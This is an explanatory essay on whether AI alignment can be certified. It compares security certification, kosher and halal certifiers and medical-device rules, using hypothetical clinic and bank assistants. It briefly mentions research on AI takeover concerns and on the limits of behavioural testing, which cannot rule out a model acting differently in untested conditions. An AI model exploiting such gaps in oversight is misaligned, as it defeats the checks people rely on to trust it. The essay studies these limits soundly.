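# Whether AI alignment can be certified when it depends on who is affected and where the system is used

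## What a certificate says, and what alignment is relative to

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts in line with the intentions and values of specified people. Developers work on it when they train a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text) to follow instructions, be truthful and refuse dangerous requests. A certificate is an independent body's written statement that something meets stated criteria. People rely on certificates for things they cannot check themselves, such as the wiring in a kettle or the sterility of a syringe, and an AI system is even harder for its buyer to check. It is hard to say what a certifier could honestly write about alignment, because alignment always depends on which people are involved and where the system is used.

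Suppose a clinic and a bank use the same language model. The clinic has it answer patients' messages, explain how to take medicines the doctor has already prescribed, book appointments and pass anything alarming to a nurse. The bank uses it as a sales agent in its app, with instructions to recommend the bank's loans and credit cards. When a patient writes that her chest has been tight since lunch, the clinic wants the model to hand her over to a nurse quickly, and to err on the side of handing over. When a customer writes that he will run out of money before Friday, the bank wants the model to offer him a card. He might do better to ask his employer for an advance, but advising him to do so would serve his interests but not the bank's. Even someone who understood every number inside the model couldn't say whether it is aligned without knowing which people and which setting are meant.

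Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what has to fit what. They find that researchers give at least three accounts. Some ask whether a model's measurable behaviour fits its developer's intentions. Others ask whether a system at work in realistic conditions fits an outside norm, such as fairness. Researchers who worry about far more capable future systems ask whether such a system would aim to take control from humans. A change can help on one account and hurt on another. For example, making a model less prone to invent facts is good for the clinic's patients, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object because it also makes the system more competent. The word "aligned" alone on a certificate would therefore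 be ambiguous even among specialists.

### Scope and criterion

Moving the model from the clinic to the bank changed both the aims and the setting. Suppose instead that the clinic keeps all its aims but opens the assistant to patients who write in Polish, or lets it run at night, when no nurse is there to take over. The assistant may now fall short of those aims. This is dependence on setting, where the setting is the users, task, surrounding software, rules and human oversight amid which a system operates. A certifier can address this dependence through the certificate's scope, meaning the product version, users, uses and conditions it covers. The certifier can test the assistant at night and in Polish, or write the certificate so that it excludes both.

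Verdicts can differ even when the setting stays the same, with the same bank, the same app and the same thousand conversations. The bank counts a conversation as good if the customer takes a product and the agent has told him nothing false. A consumer group counts it as good if he ends up with a product that suits his income, or with none. Two assessors applying these different criteria could read the same transcripts, agree on every fact in them and return opposite verdicts, and more testing would not resolve the disagreement. This is dependence on stakeholders, where a stakeholder is anyone who uses, deploys or is affected by a system, including people who never touch it. Somebody has to decide whose criterion applies before the measuring starts.

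*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction that fits the bank's case. A system is directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when its goals also take account of everyone it affects. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation model that raises engagement on a social network, as its developer wanted, but also raises political polarisation. The developer finds out and carries on. Because the model already achieves the developer's goal, better engineering towards that goal would not fix the polarisation.

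Alignment can involve more parties than the operator and society. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, name four: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They argue that an assistant can be misaligned by disproportionately favouring one party at another's expense, for example by favouring society over the user when a collective goal unduly limits the user's freedom. The developer's role is easy to overlook. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI decision support, found that models from two vendors gave materially different ranges of recommendations under identical protocols. Organisations that use such models cannot observe or change the settings responsible, so a clinic may adopt a vendor's weighting of patients against staff without knowing that it exists.

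Some failures count as failures by everyone's criterion. Gabriel and Keeling single out cases in which a system harms the user or society and benefits no one. An assistant that doubles a patient's dose, for example, fails by the criteria of the clinic, the patient and the developer. Requirements that rule out such failures are the easiest to certify, and they make up a good deal of practical safety.

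A more ambitious approach is to base the criterion on the system's job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, which all relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. This works rather well for the clinic, because medicine already has settled ideas of what an assistant owes a patient. It works less well for the bank, because the dispute there is about what a sales agent owes a customer.

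### The case for continual governance

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the strongest general case against certifying alignment once and for all. LaCroix uses a model from economics in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who may then do something the principal did not want. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters with representatives. In LaCroix's version, people are the principals and the AI system is the agent, and the arrangement can go wrong along three axes.

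The objectives axis concerns the gap between what the system optimises and what people want from it. Developers can seldom write the real goal as a formula, so they substitute something measurable. LaCroix's example is software that learns from arrest records to predict where crime will occur. Those records reflect where police patrolled as much as where crime occurred. The software sends more police to the same districts, they make more arrests there, and the new records confirm the prediction.

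The information axis concerns what the principals can see and check. Economists distinguish hidden action, which the principal cannot observe, from qualities the principal could not assess before handing over the task and conduct that an outsider such as a court cannot verify. A clinic that rents a language model has all three problems. Even a system with a perfect objective can fail on this axis, because nobody can notice when it goes wrong.

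The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix distinguishes people who build, sell, regulate or use a system from people who are only affected by it, and expects the worst misalignment where the two groups do not overlap. A model can be well aligned relative to one principal while being badly aligned relative to another.

Progress on one axis can set back another. Bringing in more principals makes the objective harder to state, and a subtler objective may need data and training methods that make the system more opaque. These trade-offs also shift as models, data and social conditions change. LaCroix concludes that the idea of complete alignment for everyone is incoherent for any sufficiently complex system. It makes more sense to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, and institutions have to keep asking this through audits, incident reports and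 procedures that let people contest a system's use. Alignment is easier for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because scientists can state its goal exactly and few parties have a direct stake in it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar argument. People's values differ and change, and an AI system may help change the values by which people later judge it. Großmann wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society rather than reliance on one-time certification. But Großmann also insists that people fix the alignment target in advance, since otherwise almost any bad outcome can pass for misalignment in hindsight, and grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. A certifier could assess a system against such a target under such conditions.

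These arguments rule out an unqualified certificate of alignment that never expires, but they are much weaker against a narrow, dated one. LaCroix also makes an argument that, if correct, would be a more serious problem for narrow certificates. He argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for complex goals, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between a stand-in and the real goal would let developers build a better stand-in, and they have no such measure. This seems too quick, because a measure can be good enough to check a system without being practical for building a better one. Three physicians, for example, might judge 300 of the clinic's conversations very well but work far too slowly for anyone to train a model on their verdicts. LaCroix is more convincing when he observes that every benchmark contains a decision about which errors matter, and to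 whom.

### Relative does not mean subjective

Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, but fit is still a matter of fact. Two shop assistants who measure the same foot with the same gauge will agree, and a customer who buys the wrong size has made a factual mistake. The dependence on the foot rules out only a label that says the shoe fits without specifying which foot.

Sales law has long recognized such a property. Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most American sales law, creates an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In the D.C. Code's version, the warranty arises when the seller, at the time of contracting, has reason to know the particular purpose for which the buyer needs the goods and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose them. The official comment uses the example of shoes. People generally buy shoes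 to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has picked a certain pair for climbing mountains. The seller can then breach the warranty if the shoes are unfit for climbing, even if they are good for ordinary walking.

The buyer need not spell the purpose out if the circumstances make it plain. The buyer must really be relying on the seller, however, and one who insists on a particular brand is not. A seller can exclude the warranty, but only in conspicuous writing. Put the clinic in the buyer's place. If a vendor hears what the clinic needs and recommends an assistant for it, the vendor has taken on the question of fit. If the clinic demands a famous model by name, it has kept that question for itself. (The comparison is an analogy: the provision covers goods, and American courts have disagreed over whether software counts as goods.)

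Two features of the warranty carry over to certification. First, what the parties know at the time of sale fixes the purpose, so nobody can invent it afterwards, which is what Großmann asks of an alignment target. Second, the standard comes from the buyer's need, whereas medical-device law starts from the use that the maker names. Neither approach guarantees that third parties' interests count. The clinic's patient is not the buyer, so her interests count under the warranty only as far as they are part of the clinic's purpose.

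### The vocabulary of certification

The international vocabulary for this work comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They define a standard as a published document that sets out requirements or guidance for general use. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so an unstated hope that a model will be good does not qualify.

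Certification comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A developer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. A customer can examine a supplier's product in its own interest, but that is not certification either. A consultant who audits a developer on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as part of the developer, even if the consultant appears independent.

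An audit is a way to gather the evidence. ISO/IEC describe it as obtaining relevant information about something and objectively evaluating how far it meets requirements set before the audit began. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that build the most capable models, adds that the auditor's report should give the conditions under which its conclusion is valid.

An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory, and that ISO itself does not certify anyone, although companies often say they are "ISO certified". A statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

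The vocabulary also provides part of a reply to LaCroix. Certifiers have long accepted that products and factories can change after inspection. Surveillance means repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms something that has already happened, from validation, which confirms only that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. The claim that an assistant missed none of last month's emergencies can be verified, while the claim that it will look after next year's patients can at most be validated.

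### The full form of a certifiable claim

Put together, these requirements give a sentence with blanks in it:

*This version, in this configuration, meets criterion K, for users U and affected people A, in setting C, on date t, on evidence E.*

An invented certificate for the clinic assistant might fill the blanks as follows.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the clinic assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2 of the assistant, on one named release of the language model |
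| Configuration | The clinic's written instructions; access to the appointment calendar but not to medical records; automatic handover to a nurse |
| Criterion K | Misses fewer than 1 in 100 messages that describe a warning sign on the clinic's list; hands over no more than 1 in 5 of the other messages |
| Users U | Registered adult patients writing in English |
| Affected people A | Those patients, relatives on whose behalf they write, the nurses, and other patients waiting for a nurse |
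| Setting C | Opening hours, with a nurse who answers handovers within ten minutes |
| Date t | 1 December 2026, with a new assessment after any change of version or configuration |
| Evidence E | A random sample of the clinic's own messages, which two physicians classified: 300 with a warning sign, none missed; 1,000 without, 140 handed over |

Criterion K has two halves because the people in row A want different things. An assistant that handed every message to the nurses would pass the first half perfectly, but it would overload them, and a patient with a real emergency would wait behind the rest. The certificate should name whoever chose "1 in 5". A fair procedure for choosing that figure would help, though LaCroix warns that agreeing on a procedure doesn't fix imperfect measures or make systems less opaque.

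The evidence supports the first half of K. If the assistant missed 1 warning in 100, its chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a miss would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So the clinic can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. This calculation holds only for messages of the kind sampled, so a children's hospital could not use the figure.

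*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows why a certifier cannot drop the setting and the evidence and simply prove that the assistant behaves well on every possible message. Over an open-ended range of inputs, a certification procedure can achieve any two of the following, but not all three: never passing a misaligned system, never rejecting an aligned one, and finishing in reasonable time. One obstacle is that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, checking such properties exactly takes unmanageably long for large neural networks in the worst case. The other is that a certifier can ask only finitely many questions.

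Agarwal illustrates the second obstacle with a toy system that answers 1 to every number above some threshold between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only in how they answer numbers between those two values, so a tester who never asks about that range cannot tell which system is aligned. A tester who knew the limit could ask about numbers close to 0.05, but nobody knows which inputs would reveal such differences in a language model. Guarantees are still possible over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem also does not rule out statistical claims like the clinic's, which give a rate for a stated kind of message rather than a guarantee for every input. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that passing behavioural tests is evidence about the conditions tested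 but does not rule out different behaviour elsewhere.

The bank could obtain a certificate in the same form. Its criterion might be that the sales agent misstates a fee in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, for adult customers, in the bank's own app. Even if the certificate were accurate, it would not help the customer who runs out of money before Friday decide whether to take the card.

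## Two older precedents: computer security and religious food rules

Long before anyone tried to certify an AI system, certifiers of computer security and religious food had to assess properties that are relative in a similar way. A computer's security depends on who might attack it and where it is used, so a machine that is safe in a locked office may be vulnerable on the open internet. Security certifiers therefore write down the setting and test the product against it. Observant Muslims have different interpretations of the rules for whether a chicken is fit to eat, so food certifiers compete, and each community can choose one whose rules it accepts.

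### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria are an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for judging the security of computer products. They grew partly out of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria, which were designed for the military. Under the Orange Book, government engineers examined each system to see how well it kept classified information secret. Anderson and Fuloria recall in *Certification and Evaluation* that this often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind others on the market. The Common Criteria handed most of the work to commercial laboratories, which vendors pay and governments license. They also let people outside the military say which threats matter. Smartcard makers, for example, may worry more about tampering than about secrecy.

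An evaluation starts by defining what the evaluators will examine, which Common Criteria (2022) calls the target of evaluation. This can be a whole product, several products together or one part of a product, such as the encryption component of a chip. Nobody may present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. An operating system can run with many combinations of settings, some of them insecure, so the target usually comes with instructions that allow only one or a few configurations.

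The vendor then writes a document called the security target. It lists what needs protecting, the threats, any rules of the organisation that will use the product, and assumptions about the surroundings. Typical assumptions are that users won't write down their passwords and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. The vendor also divides the work of countering the threats between the product and its surroundings, and evaluators check only the product's share. They treat the assumptions as true, and under the standard these "are not tested in any way". As safeguards, the vendor may not assume anything about how the product itself behaves, and evaluators may object to an assumption that is unrealistic for that type of product.

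The result is conditional. If the surroundings are as described and the product meets its requirements, the two together counter the listed threats. In a Common Criteria evaluation of the clinic's AI assistant, one assumption would be that the nurse answers handovers within ten minutes. The laboratory would test whether the assistant hands over the patient with the tight chest, but not how quickly the nurse answers.

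A vendor who writes the list of threats alone can pick easy ones. A protection profile addresses this problem by setting requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems or smartcards, without referring to any one vendor's version. A group of buyers can write a profile to state what they need before testing starts, and vendors can then claim that their products conform to it. Products are also easier to compare when several vendors have to meet the same requirements.

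But evaluators do not ask whether the writers of a profile chose the right problem. The standard takes the list of threats, policies and assumptions as given and does not cover how to derive it, though it warns that the usefulness of the result depends heavily on the list's quality. Anderson and Fuloria give an example of how much power this gives the writers. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, were insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then either accept the French design or cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it accepted the design.

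The last element is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), a rating from 1 to 7 of how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. A higher level gives more confidence that the product meets its requirements, but it does not make the requirements more demanding. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a buyer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could correctly receive an EAL4 rating for software that very reliably paints the screen red, even though it would be useless to that buyer.

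### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system received EAL4 certification. Microsoft (2002) included a statement in its announcement from Richard Clarke, chair of the US president's board on protecting critical infrastructure, who called the certification "a great step forward" that gave customers more assurance.

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which ran the American scheme, described the certificate in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with the third service pack and one additional fix. The requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a standard profile for operating systems. NIAP expected buyers to use the system in what it called "a relatively benign environment". All the information on the system would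 be equally sensitive, and every user would be cleared for that level. The administrators would be competent and honest. The whole network would be under one management, with the machines in controlled premises and the communication lines protected.

Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought this made the certificate nearly worthless for most Windows buyers. By its own description, the profile suited a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faced inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. It was not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro advised buyers not to connect the system to the internet, run e-mail on it, or install software unless they trusted its developer completely. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars on documents showing that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

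Shapiro overstated the case in places. The environment was not entirely benign, since NIAP also warns in its report that users may not be trustworthy and may try to bypass the security controls. Shapiro also wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. But the standard's description of EAL4, quoted by Hughes (2002) in the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, includes analysis of part of the program itself and an independent search for vulnerabilities. According to NIAP, the evaluators installed Windows in five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, and added tests where they thought Microsoft's were weak.

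Hughes also pointed out that the profile describes its environment as one of "moderate" risk, which sounds more useful than Shapiro allowed. Shapiro (2002) replied that the word was unfortunate. He wrote that people who worked with the Common Criteria feared buyers would think real assurance was impossibly difficult, and so they had fallen into a kind of grade inflation.

Shapiro's central point still holds after these corrections, because a rating has no practical meaning until the buyer knows which requirements it refers to. He didn't blame only Microsoft. The company had used the most complete profile then standardised for operating systems, and he thought commercial Unix systems were no better. No stricter profile existed, and someone had to want one enough to write it. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, noted that profiles were optional, took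 independent groups a lot of time and effort, and had not caught on as their designers had probably expected.

The certificate was precise and public, but even if it was accurate, its scope was too narrow. It covered concerns that an office with a closed network might have, while Microsoft sold the same product to millions of people in other situations.

### Whether buyers read the assumptions

Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, a guide for administrators, listed each of the assumptions, including that administrators are neither careless nor hostile. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current edition of the standard's first part, advises purchasers to consider whether an evaluated product suits their own situation. There is little direct evidence on whether many of them do.

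Anderson and Fuloria's most telling case comes from a separate American scheme for encryption equipment. IBM sold banks a device for guarding cryptographic keys, which was the first product to reach that scheme's highest level. The certificate covered the hardware but not the software that IBM supplied to run on it, and researchers at Cambridge later found serious flaws in the software. Anderson and Fuloria report, without giving figures, that most of IBM's customers had not known the software wasn't covered, and that IBM did little to tell them. These customers were banks, which had more reason and more money to check than a clinic would.

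*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It surveyed about 60 people at firms that make computer products, and about 37 per cent strongly agreed that Common Criteria certification does not seem to be a key driver of commercial customers' purchases. One buyer of security products said the deciding factors were real-world performance and ease of management. Sun and colleagues asked buyers which certificates they look for and which assurance levels their products have, but not about the detailed terms of the certificates. They also found many respondents through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so ordinary buyers probably know less about certification than these respondents did.

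An older idea would make it matter less whether buyers read anything. In 1970 a task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware advised the US Defense Department on protecting classified information in shared computers. According to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012), Ware's report proposed certifying a system's design and then, separately, each installation of it. Inspectors would check on site that the safeguards were present and working, and that the organisation's procedures and staff structure supported them. Certifiers would repeat these checks periodically. The Common Criteria adopted only the design certification. In the clinic's case, somebody would time the nurse as part of certifying the installation.

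The American scheme now evaluates products only against protection profiles that it has approved. A rule from February 2025, which the testing laboratory atsec describes in *Understanding Policy Letter 12*, requires the profile to cover the product's primary marketed purpose. This makes it harder for a vendor to get a minor feature certified and then use the certificate to advertise the whole product. The rule does not address buyers who use the product in an environment it was not certified for.

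### Kosher food and rival certifiers

Kosher food satisfies Jewish dietary law. A shopper cannot tell by looking at a biscuit whether its fat came from a permitted source, so somebody has to vouch for it. In many European Jewish communities, a government-backed council licensed everyone who slaughtered and sold kosher meat. Lytton argues in *Jewish Foodways and Religious Self-Governance* that religious liberty and free markets made such a system impossible in America. Immigrants from different backgrounds founded rival synagogues, and anyone who disliked one rabbi's ruling could join another congregation.

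For a long time the result was fraud on a large scale. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Public inspectors could not cope. By the late 1930s the city and the state together had 16 inspectors, while the city alone had 18,000 kosher food businesses. These figures come from an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

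Private agencies reformed kosher certification. Before them, according to Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, consumers often did not know which rabbi had supervised their food, or whether any had. Each agency now puts its own symbol on the packet, such as the Orthodox Union's U inside an O, and depends on that symbol's reputation. Lytton (2013), in *Kosher*, counts more than three hundred private certifiers in the United States. Food companies pay them to inspect their factories because the symbol increases sales. A manager at the company behind Duncan Hines recalled that sales of a cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose by 40 per cent in two months after the Orthodox Union certified it.

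Companies pay the kosher agencies that inspect them, an arrangement that often leads to lax inspection. According to the article for the Cato Institute, it has not done so here because the agencies depend on one another. The agency that certifies an ice cream has to rely on whichever agency certified the vanilla extract in it, and if the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream. So certifiers of finished products check the standards and inspections of those who certify ingredients, and refuse ingredients certified by agencies they don't trust. A vanilla producer who wants to sell to every ice-cream maker therefore has a reason to choose an agency that even strict certifiers accept. Five large agencies hold more than 80 per cent of the market, which makes it easier to agree on common standards and to let others know when an agency has become lax.

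The other safeguard is the customers. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher. Only 8 per cent of them, roughly a million people, are religious Jews; the rest have reasons such as allergies, vegetarianism or a belief that it is safer. The religious Jews read labels closely. They call an agency when a product marked as free of dairy lists milk among its ingredients, or when a symbol looks counterfeit, and they warn each other. The other buyers benefit without having to check for themselves.

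The article argues for private regulation by describing incentives rather than measuring results, and it gives no present-day figure to compare with the 40 per cent of 1925. It concedes that the same arrangement has failed badly elsewhere. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008–2009 that killed nine people. No community of label-readers could have noticed the contamination, since salmonella does not appear on a list of ingredients.

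### The dispute over stunning

The kosher agencies agree on much, but halal certifiers in Britain, who certify food as permissible under Islamic law, disagree publicly about what they are certifying. British law requires slaughterhouses to stun farm animals so that they are unconscious when they die, but RSPCA Assured's *Non-stun slaughter in the UK* explains that religious slaughter is exempt. Muslims can therefore choose whether to stun animals before slaughter, and they disagree about whether to do so.

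Islamic law requires the animal to be alive when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and one of the main objections to stunning is that it might kill the animal first. Many Muslims accept electrical stunning that an animal would recover from if its throat were not cut. The Halal Food Authority (HFA) certifies meat produced this way, but its rival, the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC), does not. The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation (2022), a campaign group, reports that 58 per cent of the animals killed by halal methods in the UK in 2018 had been stunned, so a family that follows HMC's rule would have to refuse the meat from those stunned animals.

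Part of this dispute is factual, and two inspectors could settle it by stunning a hundred sheep without cutting them and counting how many got up again. The rest is about the rule, which counting can't settle. The religious advice site SeekersGuidance says in *Stunning Chickens and Halal Certification* that stunning is forbidden even when the bird survives it, but that the meat is still permissible to eat. It recommends HMC as the better certifier to rely on in Britain. Someone who accepts that view can agree with the HFA about whether each bird survived stunning and still prefer to buy meat certified by HMC.

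Competition between the two bodies lets each family follow its own scholars, provided the family knows how the bodies differ. *Certification of Halal Meat in the UK* (2013), a report from the University of Cambridge, found that many ordinary Muslims did not know, or were confused about, why the two bodies existed and how they differed. Meat certified by either body was sold as halal. Competition also put pressure on suppliers. The National Secular Society, which campaigns against slaughter without stunning, says that some suppliers switched to unstunned meat and paid thousands of pounds for HMC's certificate because they feared losing their customers' trust. The society is partisan, but the pressure it describes pushes suppliers towards the stricter standard.

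In computer security, commercial pressure has often pushed standards down instead. The vendor chooses the laboratory, and Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. They knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. The difference is better explained by whether buyers care about the criterion than by who pays, since vendors and food companies both pay for their own inspections. Observant shoppers want the rule kept and will stop buying products with a mark they distrust, whereas a purchasing department may need only the certificate that its procurement rules require. Anyone who proposes private bodies to verify AI systems has to say which kind of buyer would rely on their certificates.

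The Cambridge report, as summarised in Halal Focus' *Building for the Future Blog*, recommended a modest remedy for the confusion. Certifiers should state on the label whether the animal was stunned and whether a machine slaughtered it, and should stop calling each other's meat "not halal". Buyers could then apply whichever rule they follow. A certifier of the bank's AI sales agent could similarly publish how often the agent offers a credit card to customers who say they are short of money. The bank and the consumer group could both use that figure, though they would still reach opposite verdicts.

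### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The Common Criteria are the better model for the clinic. An association of clinics could write a protection profile for assistants that answer patients' messages, with patients and nurses at the table, and vendors could submit their products against it. The profile would settle in advance how many needless handovers are acceptable, which each vendor would otherwise decide alone. (Who should sit on such a committee is a problem that European standards bodies know well.)

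The testing would be harder to copy. The Windows evaluators could list the points where users and other programs interact with the system's security functions, and they concluded that Microsoft's tests and their own had covered all those functions. Nobody can list every message a patient might write, so the laboratory would have to rely on samples and rates, as the clinic's certificate did.

Software also changes after the inspection, and the Common Criteria have never handled this well. Evaluations typically take six months to a year, and one vendor told Sun and colleagues that the approved release "is years old by the time certification is obtained". Another pointed out that cloud software may change every month. A buyer who wanted to keep the certified version of Windows 2000 had to stay with one service pack and one fix, and so do without later security repairs. The European Union has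 amended the EU-wide scheme that replaced the national Common Criteria schemes for new certificates. The scheme now distinguishes major changes from minor ones, which have only a limited effect on what the certificate assures. That distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody can tell from the size of an adjustment how far the model's answers will shift. A kosher inspector has an easier job, because a sealed packet stays as it was on the day of packing even if the factory changes its recipe between visits. An assistant that runs on a vendor's computers can change between one patient's message and the next.

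Rival certifiers look like the better model for the bank, where people disagree about what a sales agent owes a customer. A consumer group could certify agents by its own criterion, and customers who trusted the group could look for its mark when choosing a bank. This would work only if customers had a real choice of banks and some way of noticing when the mark was undeserved. Kosher shoppers catch errors because they can read the ingredients, but a bank customer who gets one piece of poor advice cannot tell whether the agent gives such advice to one person in a hundred or one in three. The consumer group would therefore need access to the bank's records.

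Choice does not protect people affected by a system that somebody else chose. A family that distrusts HFA's mark can buy other meat, and is not harmed by what its neighbours eat. But the clinic's patients who wait longer because of the assistant's false alarms may never have used it, and they had no say in who certified it. Payment card customers have already faced a similar problem. British banks introduced terminals for entering PINs that their trade association had approved as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had examined them, but no government body had issued a certificate, and the association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. Researchers then showed that the two most common terminals were easy to tamper with. Murdoch and colleagues write that when customers disputed withdrawals or purchases, banks asked courts and adjudicators to rely on certification,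 and frequently did not disclose the reports behind it. The customers stood to lose money even though they had chosen neither the terminal nor the laboratory.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory and the type of certificate when other people must rely on the result, and that publishing the reports would help. The sheep is in a similar position in halal slaughter, since it has no say in whether it is stunned. Britain's Parliament made stunning the general rule and decided how far religious communities could depart from it, rather than leaving the sheep's interest to competition between HFA and HMC.

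## Medical devices: approval tied to a stated purpose

Patients rarely choose the equipment that doctors use on them, and few could judge it if they did. Governments therefore regulate medical devices rather than leaving them to rival certifiers. Regulators assess whether a device does what its maker says it is for, not whether it is good in general. For example, the maker of a forehead thermometer has to show that it measures temperature for the people and in the conditions that its instructions describe.

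The legal term for this stated use is "intended purpose". As with the security target in a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker writes it and assessors judge the product against it. But the intended purpose also determines whether device law applies to the product and, if so, how much proof the maker needs.

### How the purpose sets the test

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, defines intended purpose in Article 2(12) as "the use for which a device is intended" according to the maker's own statements, not those of a hospital or patient. The maker can state this use on the label, in the instructions, in advertising or sales statements, or in the clinical evaluation, where the maker assesses the evidence that the device works.

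The American definition of intended use, in section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their words, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so an American official can look beyond the maker's documents. But a firm's knowledge that doctors use its approved device for something else is not enough, by itself, to show that the firm intends that use. If a company built a chatbot to interpret X-rays and advertised it as a toy, an American official could cite the design as evidence of its intended use. A European official would start from the advertisement, although the EU's highest court has now given the product's function a role too.

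A product can be a medical device only if its purpose is medical, which in the EU includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease. The purpose also determines the device's risk class. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, explains the British classes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest, generally declare conformity themselves. From Class IIa upwards, they need a certificate from an outside body. Software usually belongs in Class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which means that it provides a diagnosis by itself or decisive information for one, or that its maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. The EU Regulation has a separate rule for software, under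 which the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

The British rules would treat the clinic's AI assistant differently depending on its function. An assistant that only booked appointments would be an office tool. If its maker said it picked out messages describing signs of a heart attack, it would very probably be a medical device. If it also told the patient with the tight chest that she might have angina, it would probably be in Class IIa, and the maker would need an outside certificate. All of these products could run on the same language model with different instructions.

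Besides the task, a purpose statement has to cover the target users, the clinical context, and how the device's outputs should influence decisions, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report on a discussion held in February 2026. A made-up statement for the clinic assistant might be: "Sorts written messages in English from registered adult patients, during opening hours, so that a nurse can see urgent ones first and decide what to do." The word "adult" means that testers need not include messages from parents writing about a baby, and the last few words make the nurse, rather than the assistant, responsible for the decision.

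Such a statement supplies most of the details a certifiable claim needs, which is the method's main achievement. A tester can check whether a language model picks out adults' urgent messages, and may find that the maker's claim is false, but nobody can test whether the model is good for patients. The EU AI Act uses the same idea, defining intended purpose by the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. But the stated purpose doesn't set a limit on missed emergencies, so that criterion has to come from elsewhere.

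### Off-label use and changed purposes

Off-label use means using a device outside its stated purpose. A surgeon may do this knowingly, for instance by fitting a child with a device approved only for adults because nobody makes a smaller one. The law generally restricts what the maker may claim more than what the surgeon may do. The surgeon is responsible for the decision, and the device's approval is no evidence that the off-label use will go well.

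Patients, as well as professionals, can use a language model off-label. The surgeon had to decide to depart from the label, but a mother at the clinic can do so just by typing a question about her son's rash. People at the MHRA workshop pointed out that lay users may not know what a product has been validated for, or recognise when it goes beyond that. They suggested that the health service and outside clinicians could serve as "smoke detectors".

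Products built on generative AI can also depart from their purpose without a user asking them to. MHRA acknowledges that they may invent information or add outputs their makers did not intend. In its view, neither these outputs nor misuse by users inherently creates a new intended purpose. It would be odd if a note-taking program became a diagnostic device because it once made up a diagnosis. But under this view, a product can keep its legal category while behaving like a different kind of product. MHRA expects makers to prevent this by designing their products to behave consistently with the stated purpose.

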